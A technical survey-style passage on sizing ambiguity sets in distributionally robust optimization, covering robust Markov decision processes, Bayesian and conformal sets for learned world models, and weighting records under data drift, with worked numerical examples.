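
### Scenarios the set has to contain

An expert may find it easier to describe a bad situation than to give a range. Suppose the expert wants protection if the bridge on the original route closes on 5% of trips, each of which then costs 1. None of the 100 recorded trips cost that much. The scenario keeps 95% of the recorded distribution and puts the other 5% at a cost of 1, so its mean is 0.335. Each kind of set needs a different size to contain it:

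| Ambiguity set | Smallest size that contains the scenario |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball | $r = 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.035$ |
| KL ball that only reweights the record | No radius is large enough |
| KL ball with the record as first argument | $r = -\log 0.95 = 0.051$ |
| Moment-based set | $\gamma_1 = 0.031$, $\gamma_2 = 1.56$ |

The Wasserstein ball's worst-case mean is then 0.335, the same as the scenario's. The KL ball with a radius of 0.051 has a worst-case mean of at least about 0.36, because a KL ball that contains this scenario also contains many others.

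The planner can avoid that extra caution by adding the scenario to the set without enlarging the ball. The certificate is then the larger of the ball's worst-case expected cost and the scenario's expected cost. With the earlier KL radius of 0.0135, for example, the ball's worst case is 0.333 and the scenario's expected cost is 0.335, so the certificate is 0.335.

But the scenario is an estimate, and closures might be somewhat more frequent than 5%. Hansen and Sargent's *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty* builds a set that contains the specific alternatives to the baseline model, along with models statistically close to the baseline or to those alternatives. For the route, a planner could put one Wasserstein ball of radius 0.033 around the record and another around the scenario, which gives a certificate of 0.368.

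### Beliefs too vague for a number

Some expert knowledge is even harder to put into numbers. In *The Value of Human Expertise*, Sturt (2026) considers a company that believes a local manager's past choices were probably not far from the best possible, but can't say whether they were within 10% or 30% of it. The method therefore calculates each plan's worst case at every possible percentage, and the company compares the resulting curves.

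Suppose traffic that leaves one road joins another, so that their mean costs always add up to 0.80, and each mean lies between 0.20 and 0.60. A planner choosing one road can guarantee only that its mean cost will be at most 0.60. But if an experienced driver is right that neither road averages less than 0.35, neither can average more than 0.45, and the guarantee improves to 0.45. With a figure of 0.40 from the driver, it would improve to 0.40. The planner can see the guarantee for each possible figure, along with the original 0.60, which still holds if the driver is wrong.

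Sturt proves that, when finding a plan's worst case is a convex problem, such a belief can improve the guarantee by at most the difference between two values. One is the best guarantee when the planner chooses first, and the other is the worst the adversary can do when the planner chooses second. Here they are 0.60 and 0.40, so the belief can improve the guarantee by at most 0.20. If the planner could split traffic evenly between the roads, the cost would be 0.40 whatever the adversary did, so this kind of belief would add nothing.

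### The largest radius a plan survives

Instead of choosing a radius, the planner can set a limit on cost and find the largest radius at which the certificate stays within it. Suppose the limit is 0.40, and compare the original route with the steadier one, which has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05:

| How much each route survives | Original route | Steadier route |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein radius | 0.10 | 0.05 |
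| KL radius (approx.) | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Share of trips that could cost 1 instead | 14% | 7.7% |

The original route can withstand twice the Wasserstein radius that the steadier route can, but the steadier route can withstand four times the KL radius, so the planner still has to judge which kind of error is more likely. The experts have an easier task, because they only have to say whether the actual error could exceed a stated amount.

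The planner also needs to know when another plan becomes better. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* calls a decision robust if the best choice stays the same, and a loss robust if its expected value changes little. The steadier route becomes the better choice at a KL radius of about 0.056, well below the radius of 0.125 at which the original route reaches the limit.

If the expert says that closures could affect at most 5% of trips on either route, both routes stay within the limit. If the expert is as overconfident as the financial executives were, and the true maximum is 2.7 times as high, closures could affect 13.5% of trips. The original route would still meet the limit, with a mean cost of 0.395, but the steadier route would exceed it at 0.438.

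## Sizing the set when plans run over many steps

A vehicle crossing a city makes a choice at every junction, and each choice affects which junctions it reaches next. Errors in the estimated probabilities matter at every step, so the planner needs an ambiguity set for every choice the vehicle might face. If each set is slightly too cautious, the excess caution can add up over a long plan and make its certificate almost useless.

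### The robust Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes such a problem with a list of states (here, the junctions) and a list of actions (the roads out of each junction). Taking action $a$ in state $s$ costs $c(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $p(s')$. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the planner wants one with the lowest expected total cost. A cost $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as a cost now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

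In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities for each state and action can be anything in an ambiguity set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. Researchers usually assume that these sets are rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses separately at each state and action. What it does at one junction then places no limit on what it can do at the next. Under this assumption, the lowest worst-case cost $\hat v(s)$ from each state satisfies

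$$\hat v(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat v(s') \Big\}.$$

The planner starts with a guess for $\hat v$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each round of this robust Bellman update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. The robust value function $\hat v$ gives the certificate for every starting state. If every set contains the true probabilities, the policy's true cost can't exceed its certificate.

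### The usual radius

The most common sets use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Moving a share $m$ of the probability from some states to others gives an L1 distance of $2m$, so no two distributions are more than 2 apart. For a state and action with $n$ recorded transitions, Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius as

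$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S A\,2^S}{\eta}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\eta$ the failure probability. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality:

- The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of states. For one group, the chance that this error exceeds $\psi/2$ is at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$.
- There are $2^S$ groups for each of the $SA$ pairs of state and action, so the chance that any of these errors is too large is at most $SA\,2^S e^{-n\psi^2/2}$.
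- Setting this equal to $\eta$ and solving for $\psi$ gives the radius.

In a city with 20 junctions and two roads out of each, a 95% target and 100 records for each junction and road give a radius of 0.64, so the adversary can move about a third of the probability at every step. With 10 records for each, the radius is 2.03, larger than any possible distance between distributions, so the set contains every distribution and the records have no effect on the plan.

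Most of this comes from the term $2^S$. A city with 200 junctions needs about 720 records per pair for the same radius of 0.64, or 287,000 records in total, compared with 4,000 for the city with 20 junctions. Petrik and Russell show that $S$ can replace $2^S$ in the formula if the planner knows how the states rank from best to worst. The radius for 20 junctions and 100 records per pair then falls to 0.44.

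### How caution builds up

Suppose a plan passes through ten different states, and in each of them 1% of the recorded transitions were breakdowns that ended the journey. The nominal chance of finishing is $0.99^{10}$, or 90%. The adversary can add its whole share of movable probability to the chance of a breakdown at every step:

| Records per state and action | L1 radius | Share the adversary can move | Worst-case chance of finishing |
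|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.03 | all | 0% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 32% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 10% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 3.2% | 65% |

With 10,000 records, the planner has seen about 100 breakdowns in each state. From that count alone, the planner could put the chance of a breakdown below about 1.3% per step, even at the stricter confidence level needed for 40 state-action pairs. The plan would then finish at least 87% of the time.

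Discounted problems behave similarly. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total costs of the best and worst futures differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. An adversary who can move a share $m$ of the probability adds at most $\gamma m/(1-\gamma)$ per step, and at most $\gamma m/(1-\gamma)^2$ over the whole plan. For $m$ = 2% and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 1.8, out of a largest possible total cost of 10. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 198, which exceeds the largest possible total of 100.

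Rectangular sets also don't account for the way errors in different states tend to cancel. Suppose a journey has ten legs, each with its own record of 100 trips and the same standard deviation as the original route, 0.20. If the ten estimation errors are independent, the estimated total has a standard error of 0.063, and a margin of 0.10 gives 95% confidence. A rectangular set needs a separate margin for each leg. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the legs makes each margin 0.052, and the adversary can use all ten at once, so the margin on the total is 0.52.

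A set that links the legs is less cautious. If it limits the sum of the ten squared errors, the margin for the total falls to 0.27, and the set still covers all ten means with 95% confidence. But the adversary's options on one leg now depend on its choices on the others, so the planner can't solve the problem one state at a time. When the links between states are arbitrary, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

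Some sets lie in between. A planner who believes that at most three legs can differ from their estimates can track how many deviations the adversary has left, which turns each state into four. With s-rectangular sets, the adversary chooses separately in each state but must share one budget among that state's actions. The best policy may then have to pick actions at random. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) shows that such sets can combine limits on moments with a Wasserstein distance, and that the planner can still find a policy by solving a sequence of one-stage convex problems. Work on faster methods continues, for example in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

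The planner should link the legs only if their errors are independent. If the same faulty logger omits 0.04 from every trip on every leg, the total is 0.40 too low. The rectangular margin of 0.52 then still gives a valid certificate about 97% of the time, but the linked margin of 0.27 does so only about 2% of the time.

### Protecting only the value function in use

Petrik and Russell argue that the standard sets are too large for another reason. A confidence region protects every policy and every possible value function, but the planner only uses one of each. Stated for costs, their starting point is that the certificate is valid if, in every state,

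$$\max_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat v(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p^*(s')\,\hat v(s'),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy picks, $\hat v$ is the policy's own robust value function and $p^*$ is the true distribution. The proof is short:

- The robust update leaves $\hat v$ unchanged, so under this condition an update with the true probabilities gives at most $\hat v$.
- Lower future costs can never lead to a higher result, so repeating the true update can't raise the values again.
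- The repeated updates converge to the policy's true cost, which is therefore at most $\hat v$.

A set can meet this condition without containing $p^*$. A confidence region guarantees more, because with high probability it satisfies the inequality for all value functions at once, including one chosen with knowledge of $p^*$. Under the Bayesian interpretation, the inequality only needs to hold with high posterior probability for the value function that the planner computes, just as it only needs to hold for the chosen plan in one-step problems.

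Suppose the future costs of the 20 next states vary like the route's trip costs, with a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.20 and a worst value of 1. With 100 records, the L1 region lets the adversary raise the expected future cost by at least 0.22. Protecting only this value function requires allowing for an increase of about 0.06, or 3.02 standard errors, after dividing the 5% among the 40 state-action pairs.

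### Credible sets and RSVF

Petrik and Russell propose two Bayesian methods. The simpler one builds a credible set, which holds a stated share of the posterior probability. For each state and action, the planner draws many distributions from the posterior and measures their L1 distances from the posterior mean. It then sets the radius so that a share $1-\eta/(SA)$ of the draws fall within it. For the 20-junction city, this is the 99.875th percentile, so only one or two of 1,000 draws fall outside the radius. Petrik and Russell assume enough draws to make the sampling error negligible.

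A credible set can be much smaller than the standard region when the prior is informative, but it still protects every value function. Their second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), protects only a short list of them:

- Start the list with one value function, such as the one for the posterior mean.
- For each state and action, and each value function on the list, use the posterior draws to find a limit that the true expected future cost stays below with probability $1-\eta/(SA)$.
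- Find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for each value function on the list, at least one distribution whose expected future cost reaches the limit. The centre of the ball is free to move.
- Solve the robust problem with these balls. If they also protect the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and repeat.

If the list has only one value function, each ball shrinks to a single pessimistic distribution, which may be far from the true one. The loop may never end, because each new set changes the value function that needs protection. Petrik and Russell suggest stopping after a fixed number of rounds and using credible sets wherever the check still fails.

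Petrik and Russell tested the methods on simulated data. In the one-step test, a single action led to five states with fixed values from 1 to 5, and the target was 95%. Over 200 datasets of each size, the certificates from confidence regions and credible sets never failed, while those from RSVF failed about 5% of the time, as intended. These comparisons somewhat favored the standard regions, because Petrik and Russell ruled out any transition missing from the data, which is risky when failures are rare.

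No certificate from any of the three methods failed in the two full problems. One was RiverSwim, a small standard benchmark, where credible sets with an uninformative prior were only slightly less cautious than confidence regions, and RSVF was clearly less cautious than both. The other was a wildlife problem with 20 population levels, in which a manager decides at each step whether to treat a growing population. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that RSVF's bounds in a similar problem were almost twice as tight as those from credible sets.

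RSVF is therefore still too cautious over many steps. Russel and Petrik give three reasons: RSVF divides the failure probability among all the states and actions, it only approximates the best set for each pair, and its sets are rectangular. The RiverSwim results come from 100 repetitions, and seeing no failures in that many runs supports a failure rate below about 3%.

The guarantee also depends on the prior. In the one-step tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the methods used, so the 5% failure rate shows only that RSVF works when the prior is right. An overly optimistic prior could make the limits too low in many states at once, and those errors would add up along the plan.

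### KL and Wasserstein sets

For a KL set, the planner can apply the chi-square rule to each state and action. With 20 possible next states, 100 records and the 5% divided among 40 state-action pairs, the radius is about 0.22. For the future costs in the earlier example, this radius raises the worst case by roughly 0.13, compared with at least 0.22 for the L1 region. With so few records per next state, the rule is no more reliable than it was for the route with 20 bins.

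Most published sample requirements for KL sets answer a different question. They take the radius as given and count the samples needed to find a nearly optimal robust policy for that radius, whether or not the set covers the truth. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one such result, for a planner who can draw samples from a simulator. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust cost, the total number of samples grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

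$$\frac{SA}{p_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest transition probability above zero. The theorem also requires at least $12\log(4S^2A/\eta)/p_{\min}$ samples for each state and action. If the rarest transition in the 20-junction city has a probability of 1%, this minimum is about 13,300.

The rarest transition matters because a KL ball of this kind excludes any transition missing from the samples. For radii below 1, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, 2026) improves on the best earlier bound by a factor of at least the order of $1/p_{\min}$ or $1/(1-\gamma)$, whichever is smaller. With $p_{\min}$ = 1% and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is about 10. The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of samples for every radius.

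Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, examines how large the radius must be for a valid certificate. In this model, one random disturbance with an unknown distribution drives every transition. In the city, for example, the same daily traffic level might affect every road. Each record then provides information about all states and actions, so the planner needs only one set, and its radius doesn't depend on the number of states. If the set contains the true distribution, the certificates for all starting states are valid simultaneously, however long the plan runs.

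Ramani's Wasserstein radius is the Fournier and Guillin radius for one-step problems. Long plans don't need a larger radius for coverage, but they make the same radius more costly. If the set has coverage, the chosen policy's excess cost is at most $2r\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{L_c}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_F)}.$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. $L_c$ limits how fast the cost of a step changes as the current state or the disturbance changes, and $L_F$ does the same for the next state. The bound requires $\gamma L_F < 1$.

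With $c_{\max}$, $L_c$ and $L_F$ all equal to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Delta$ is 200. If the disturbance is a single number between 0 and 1, the 95% radius for 100 records is 0.136, as it was for the route. The bound on excess cost is then 54, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed 10. Reducing the bound to 1 requires a radius of 0.0025 and about 295,000 records. The required sample size grows quickly with the horizon and the dimension. For a disturbance with three components, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million.

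Ramani also shows why planning with the nominal distribution alone isn't a safe alternative. In one small example, the nominal cost of the chosen policy bounds its true cost with a probability of at most 75% for any sample size, and exactly 50% for every odd sample size.

### Sets around learned world models

A robot that plans from camera images has no list of states, but it can train a neural network as its world model. Many of these compress each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes what matters for prediction. When the robot plans several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction back into the model, so errors can accumulate. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists these compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges.

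Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, protect against these errors with sets of possible prediction errors, not sets of distributions. A second network estimates how large the error is likely to be in each direction, so the set is an ellipsoid. Split-conformal prediction on held-out transitions then sets its size. For a plan of $T$ steps with failure probability $\eta$, each step is allowed a failure probability of $\eta/T$. With 40 steps and a 95% target, this is 0.125% per step, which requires at least 799 held-out transitions to get a finite set.

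The planner carries these ellipsoids forward through the plan to get a tube of latent states the robot might reach. It accepts only plans whose tube stays within the safe region and close to the calibration data. The true path then stays inside the tube with probability at least $1-\eta$, provided the errors during the plan are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The theorem also assumes that the ellipsoids computed along the planned path are large enough for the states the robot actually reaches.

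Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with about 35 runs each. The comparison below is with the same planner without tubes:

| Task | Safe runs, no tubes | Safe runs, tubes | Safe and successful, no tubes | Safe and successful, tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm within joint limits | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Moving a cube without lifting it too high | 31% | 94% | 28% | 94% |
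| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 69% | 100% | 61% | 89% |

The improvement on the last two tasks is large, but 35 safe runs out of 35 support only about 92% safety at 95% confidence.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use an ambiguity set in the usual sense, a KL ball around the model's predicted distribution for the next latent state. They set its radius with complete recorded runs:

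- At each step of a held-out run, measure the KL divergence between the latent distribution computed from the actual images and the one that the model predicted.
- Keep the largest divergence in each run.
- Use a high quantile of these largest values as the radius.

If a new run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, then with the chosen probability the radius is large enough at every step of that run. This guarantee doesn't require dividing the failure probability among the steps or assuming that errors at neighbouring steps are independent. However, the radius covers the model's error on the outcome that occurred, not the full distribution of possible outcomes.

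A KL ball in a latent space can include states that match no real situation. Seo and Bajcsy therefore also limit how much probability the adversary can give to latent states unlike those in the training data. They tested both parts of the set on a simulated car that random pushes could drive into an obstacle. In this problem they could calculate exactly which states were unsafe:

| Set | Safe states classed as unsafe | Unsafe states classed as safe |
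|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated radius | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated radius | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated radius, no limit on unfamiliar states | 75.9% | 0.0% |

Doubling a KL radius increases a small shift in the mean by only about 41%. False alarms rose far more, from 2.3% to 73.3%, probably because the adversary can use the extra shift at every step. In a second test, where the car's steering randomly reversed, doubling the radius raised false alarms less, from 3.7% to 12.6%.

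The method also worked on harder tasks. In a simulated task where a robot slides one block onto another, a filter based on the calibrated set reduced one control policy's failure rate from 54% to 19%, while a filter based on the nominal model alone left it at 54%. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the robot never completed the task. On a real robot serving fried eggs from a spatula, filtering reduced failures from 44% to 13%. Using the same set to choose among proposed actions raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, with 20 trials for each method.

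These results fall short of a formal guarantee. Seo and Bajcsy use a neural network as the adversary, and it may fail to find the worst distribution in the set. It may also choose one outside the set, because training penalizes this but doesn't prevent it. The coverage is an average over runs like those in the calibration data, and they warn that it may weaken as the adversary pushes the model's predictions away from such runs. A planner that searches hard for good plans can cause the same problem by taking the robot into situations that the calibration runs never reached.

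## Allowing for data that change over time

If growing traffic raises the route's mean cost by 0.001 with every trip, the average of the last 100 trips understates the next trip's mean cost by about 0.05. The usual 95% margin is only 0.033, so it gives a valid certificate only about 19% of the time.

The proof that coverage makes every certificate valid relies on the set containing the true distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$. Drift invalidates this guarantee because the concentration bounds behind it assume that every observation comes from the distribution the plan will face. When the data drift, their empirical distribution concentrates around an average of past distributions instead. The rest of the proof holds for any set that contains the new distribution, so the planner needs a larger radius or a better centre.

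### Sampling error plus drift

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the next outcome and $P_k$ the distribution that produced the record of age $k$, where the latest record has age 1. If the planner gives equal weight to the last $T$ records, the triangle inequality splits the error in two:

$$W_1(\hat P, P_0) \;\le\; W_1(\hat P, \bar P) + W_1(\bar P, P_0), \qquad \bar P = \frac1T\sum_{k=1}^T P_k.$$

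The first term is sampling error. The second is drift, which is at most the average of the distances $W_1(P_k,P_0)$ because we can turn $\bar P$ into $P_0$ by moving each $P_k$ to $P_0$ separately.

Suppose the sampling error is $1/\sqrt T$ and the drift is at most 0.001 per period. A record of age $k$ is at most $0.001k$ out of date, so the average over the window is at most $0.001(T+1)/2$.

| Records used | Sampling error | Drift | Radius |
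|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.151 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.501 | 0.53 |

When the data distribution drifts by $\rho$ per period, using about the latest $\rho^{-2/3}$ records gives the smallest ambiguity set, with a radius of about $1.5\rho^{1/3}$. At $\rho = 0.001$, for example, a planner with 1,000 records gets a much smaller set by discarding the oldest 900. Halving the radius requires drift eight times slower, and a longer record doesn't help.

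The best window also depends on what the planner wants to guarantee. For one route fixed in advance, the sampling margin is only $0.33/\sqrt T$, so drift outweighs the benefit of extra data after fewer trips. The best window is about 48 trips, with a total margin of 0.072, compared with 0.083 for 100 trips.

### Weighting records by age

A window of 100 gives the record of age 100 full weight and the record of age 101 none. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) lets the weights vary with age instead. Its method starts from a drift profile, a list of limits $\theta_k$ such that $W_1(P_k,P_0) \le \theta_k$. It focuses on profiles of the form $\theta_k = \rho k^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Setting $a=1$ puts a constant limit on drift per period, while $a=1/2$ suits a mean that wanders at random. Such a mean can drift past the limit by chance, and then the guarantee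 doesn't strictly apply.

The nominal distribution gives weight $w_k$ to the record of age $k$. Two numbers describe the effect of the weights:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}, \qquad \bar\theta_w = \sum_k w_k\theta_k.$$

The effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same variance. It is 100 for 100 equally weighted records and 1 if one record has all the weight. The term $\bar\theta_w$ is the weighted average drift.

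For independent records whose possible outcomes are at most 1 apart, the concentration bound is

$$\Pr\big(W_1(\hat P_w,P_0)\ge r\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-2N_{\text{eff}}\,\big(r-\bar\theta_w-cN_{\text{eff}}^{-q}\big)^2\Big)$$

whenever the inner bracket is positive. With $d$ components, $q$ is $1/d$ for $d \ge 3$ and just under 1/2 otherwise, and $c$ is a constant. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\eta$ gives the radius:

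$$r = \bar\theta_w + cN_{\text{eff}}^{-q} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2N_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

The three terms cover drift, the expected sampling distance and random variation around it. The proof deals with them in the same order:

- Imagine a second record with the same weights but with every outcome drawn from $P_0$. Pair real and imaginary outcomes as cheaply as possible. Outcomes of age $k$ then differ by at most $\theta_k$ on average, so turning one record into the other costs at most $\bar\theta_w$ on average.
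- An unequally weighted record is a mixture of equally weighted ones. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 combine 60% of an equal average of all three records, 20% of an equal average of the first two, and 20% of the first alone. Applying the Fournier and Guillin bound to each part gives the term $cN_{\text{eff}}^{-q}$.
- Replacing one record changes the distance by at most its weight, so McDiarmid's inequality gives the last term.

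The factor $N_{\text{eff}}^{-q}$ means that the curse of dimensionality remains. Keehan and colleagues suggest that the arguments used to avoid it for particular losses might extend to drifting data, but do not establish whether they do.

### Why the best weights form a triangle

To choose the weights, Keehan and colleagues use a simpler version of the bound that holds when the radius isn't too small. For a given radius, the best weights maximize $N_{\text{eff}}(r-\bar\theta_w)^2$, and they have the form

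$$w_k = \max(0,\; a_1 - a_2\theta_k)$$

for two constants $a_1$ and $a_2$. Shifting a little more weight onto a record increases the variance in proportion to the weight it already has, and increases the drift in proportion to $\theta_k$. At the optimum, the combined cost must be equal for all records in use, so the weight falls in a straight line as $\theta_k$ rises.

With steady drift, the weights are proportional to $r/\rho - k$ and reach zero at age $r/\rho$, which gives a triangle. At a radius of 0.15 and a drift of 0.001, the planner uses the last 149 records. The two traditional schemes compare as follows:

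| Weights | Effective sample size | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the last 100 records | 100 | 0.0505 |
| Exponential smoothing, each weight 2% below the one after it | 100 | 0.0505 |
| Triangle over the last 149 records | 112 | 0.0503 |

The triangle gets 12% more effective records than a window or smoothing for the same drift. A window gives too much weight to its oldest records, while smoothing gives too much to the newest and also keeps a long tail of very old ones. If the sampling error is $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, the triangle reduces the smallest possible radius only slightly, from about 0.151 with either of the others to about 0.145.

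Keehan and colleagues also consider other drift profiles and the $p$-Wasserstein distance, which penalizes long moves more heavily as $p$ rises. When $a$ times $p$ is between 1 and 2, a tuned triangle does at least as well as a tuned window or tuned smoothing and reaches at least 98% of the objective's best possible value. If drift grows very slowly with age, old records stay useful and smoothing does best.

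### Why one ball per record fails

Another approach, described in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024), combines several data sources. The planner draws a Wasserstein ball around the estimate from each source and keeps only the distributions that lie in all the balls. This can work when every source has many records, but if each past period counts as its own source, each ball is built from a single record.

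A ball around a single recorded trip needs a very large radius. Suppose just over 5% of trips cost 0 and the rest cost 1. Just over 5% of the time, the record is 0 and its distance from the true distribution is almost 0.95. A radius that gives 95% coverage for every distribution therefore can't be much below 0.95. If all the recorded costs lie between 0.05 and 0.95, each of these balls contains every possible distribution, and so does their intersection, no matter how many trips the planner has recorded.

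Keehan and colleagues show that high dimensions cause a further problem. If outcomes are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, any 2-Wasserstein ball that is centred on one record and contains the true distribution also contains the distribution with all its probability at the centre of the radius-1 ball. The distance between these two distributions approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

### The stock-ordering test

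Keehan and colleagues compared the methods by simulating a seller who orders up to ten products before knowing the demand. Each of 1,000 customers buys at most one item. An unsold unit costs 1, and a unit of unmet demand costs between 3 and 9. After every period, each product's purchase probability changes by a random amount of at most $\delta$. In each of 3,000 simulations, the seller had 100 past demands and tuned each method's settings on orders for the last 30.

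With one product and almost no drift, ordering from the plain average of all past demands was best and the intersection of balls was worst. The weighted set had the lowest cost when drift was moderate or larger, and it always did better than the intersection. With ten products, the weighted set's costs were about 11% below those of exponential smoothing at $\delta = 0.05$ and 15% below at $\delta = 0.1$. Triangular weights did about as well as the optimal ones.

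The smoothing method had no ambiguity set, so the comparison with it combines the effect of using a set with the effect of how each method handles drift. The drift was also fast relative to the purchase probabilities, which with ten products average only about 9% at the start. Because the seller tuned both the radius and the assumed drift for low cost, the results don't show how often the sets contained the true distribution.

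### Using knowledge of how the data change

A planner who knows how outcomes change over time can update old records instead of discounting them. In *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes*, Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2019) take samples from independent runs of a process at different times and use its known dynamics to calculate what each would be now. If the route's costs rise by exactly 0.001 per trip, the planner adds 0.001 to each record for every trip since. All 1,000 records then count as current, and the radius in the window example falls from 0.53 to 0.03.

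Errors in the assumed dynamics limit how much history is useful. If the assumed rise could be wrong by 0.0001 per trip, the best history length is about 460 trips, which gives a radius of 0.07. Boskos and colleagues derive a similar limit for general dynamics with bounded errors. Even when the dynamics are known exactly, a longer history reduces the radius only if outcomes don't diverge too quickly relative to the sampling rate.

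*High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2024) adds random disturbances and noisy sensors that measure only part of the system's state. The planner estimates the full state in each run, and the radius has one part for sampling error and another for estimation error. More runs can't reduce the part for estimation error below a certain minimum.

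This later work also gives sets that hold simultaneously at every time in a finite horizon. At each step, the radius is multiplied by $g$ and then increased by $b$, where $g$ is the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch a difference in one step and $b$ is an upper bound on the typical size of a disturbance. With $b = 0.01$, an initial radius of 0.05 grows after ten steps to 0.083 if $g = 0.9$ and to 0.29 if $g = 1.1$.

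Markov models handle dependence between records, which is different from drift. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) assumes that a single sequence of records comes from a Markov chain with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. Its ambiguity set is a ball around the observed frequencies of successive pairs of states, measured with a version of the KL divergence. If the radius is $r$, the probability that the chosen plan's certificate is too low eventually falls at least as fast as $e^{-rT}$.

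That certificate bounds the long-run average cost. If rain tends to follow rain, the certificate doesn't bound the expected cost of tomorrow's trip given that it is raining today. Finding the worst case is also a nonconvex problem, and the proposed algorithm is guaranteed to find only a stationary point, where the cost may be lower than the true maximum.

If conditions switch between a few regimes, the planner can build a separate set for each, as Pun, Wang and Yan do in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust CVaR Portfolio Optimization under Regime-Switching Ambiguity Set*. Each set is then based on fewer records, and a regime with no records has no set. With 90 dry trips and 10 rainy ones, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% radius of 0.14 for dry trips and 0.43 for rainy ones.

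### Correcting the radius after each miss

Adaptive conformal methods assume nothing about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, set the size of each prediction set from a quantile of recent errors and adjust the quantile after every outcome. With a target failure rate $\eta$ and a working rate $\eta_t$, the update is

$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + \kappa(\eta - m_t),$$

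where $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. A lower $\eta_t$ means a larger set. With a 5% target and a step size $\kappa$ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.00475 and each success raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 successes to undo one miss.

The long-run failure rate approaches the target for any sequence of data. If $\eta_t$ falls below zero, the set includes every outcome and misses stop, so $\eta_t$ can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates then gives

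$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t - \eta\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\eta_1,1-\eta_1)+\kappa}{\kappa T}.$$

If the working rate starts at 5%, the right-hand side is 191 divided by $T$. After 1,000 periods, the bound allows the failure rate to be off by up to 19 percentage points, and it takes about 19,100 periods to fall to one point. With a step size of 0.05, it falls to one point in only 2,000 periods, but the working rate moves ten times as far after each outcome.

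The guarantee does not apply to any particular period. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) discusses the related criticism that the original method may do well on average just by reacting to past mistakes. The paper's newer method runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have worked recently. Its limit on local coverage errors depends on how fast conditions are changing at the time.

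In a 2021 test on stock volatility, a method with a fixed failure rate did not cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected by chance. But coverage was averaged over two years of trading, so the result doesn't show how many misses came in the first days of the crisis.

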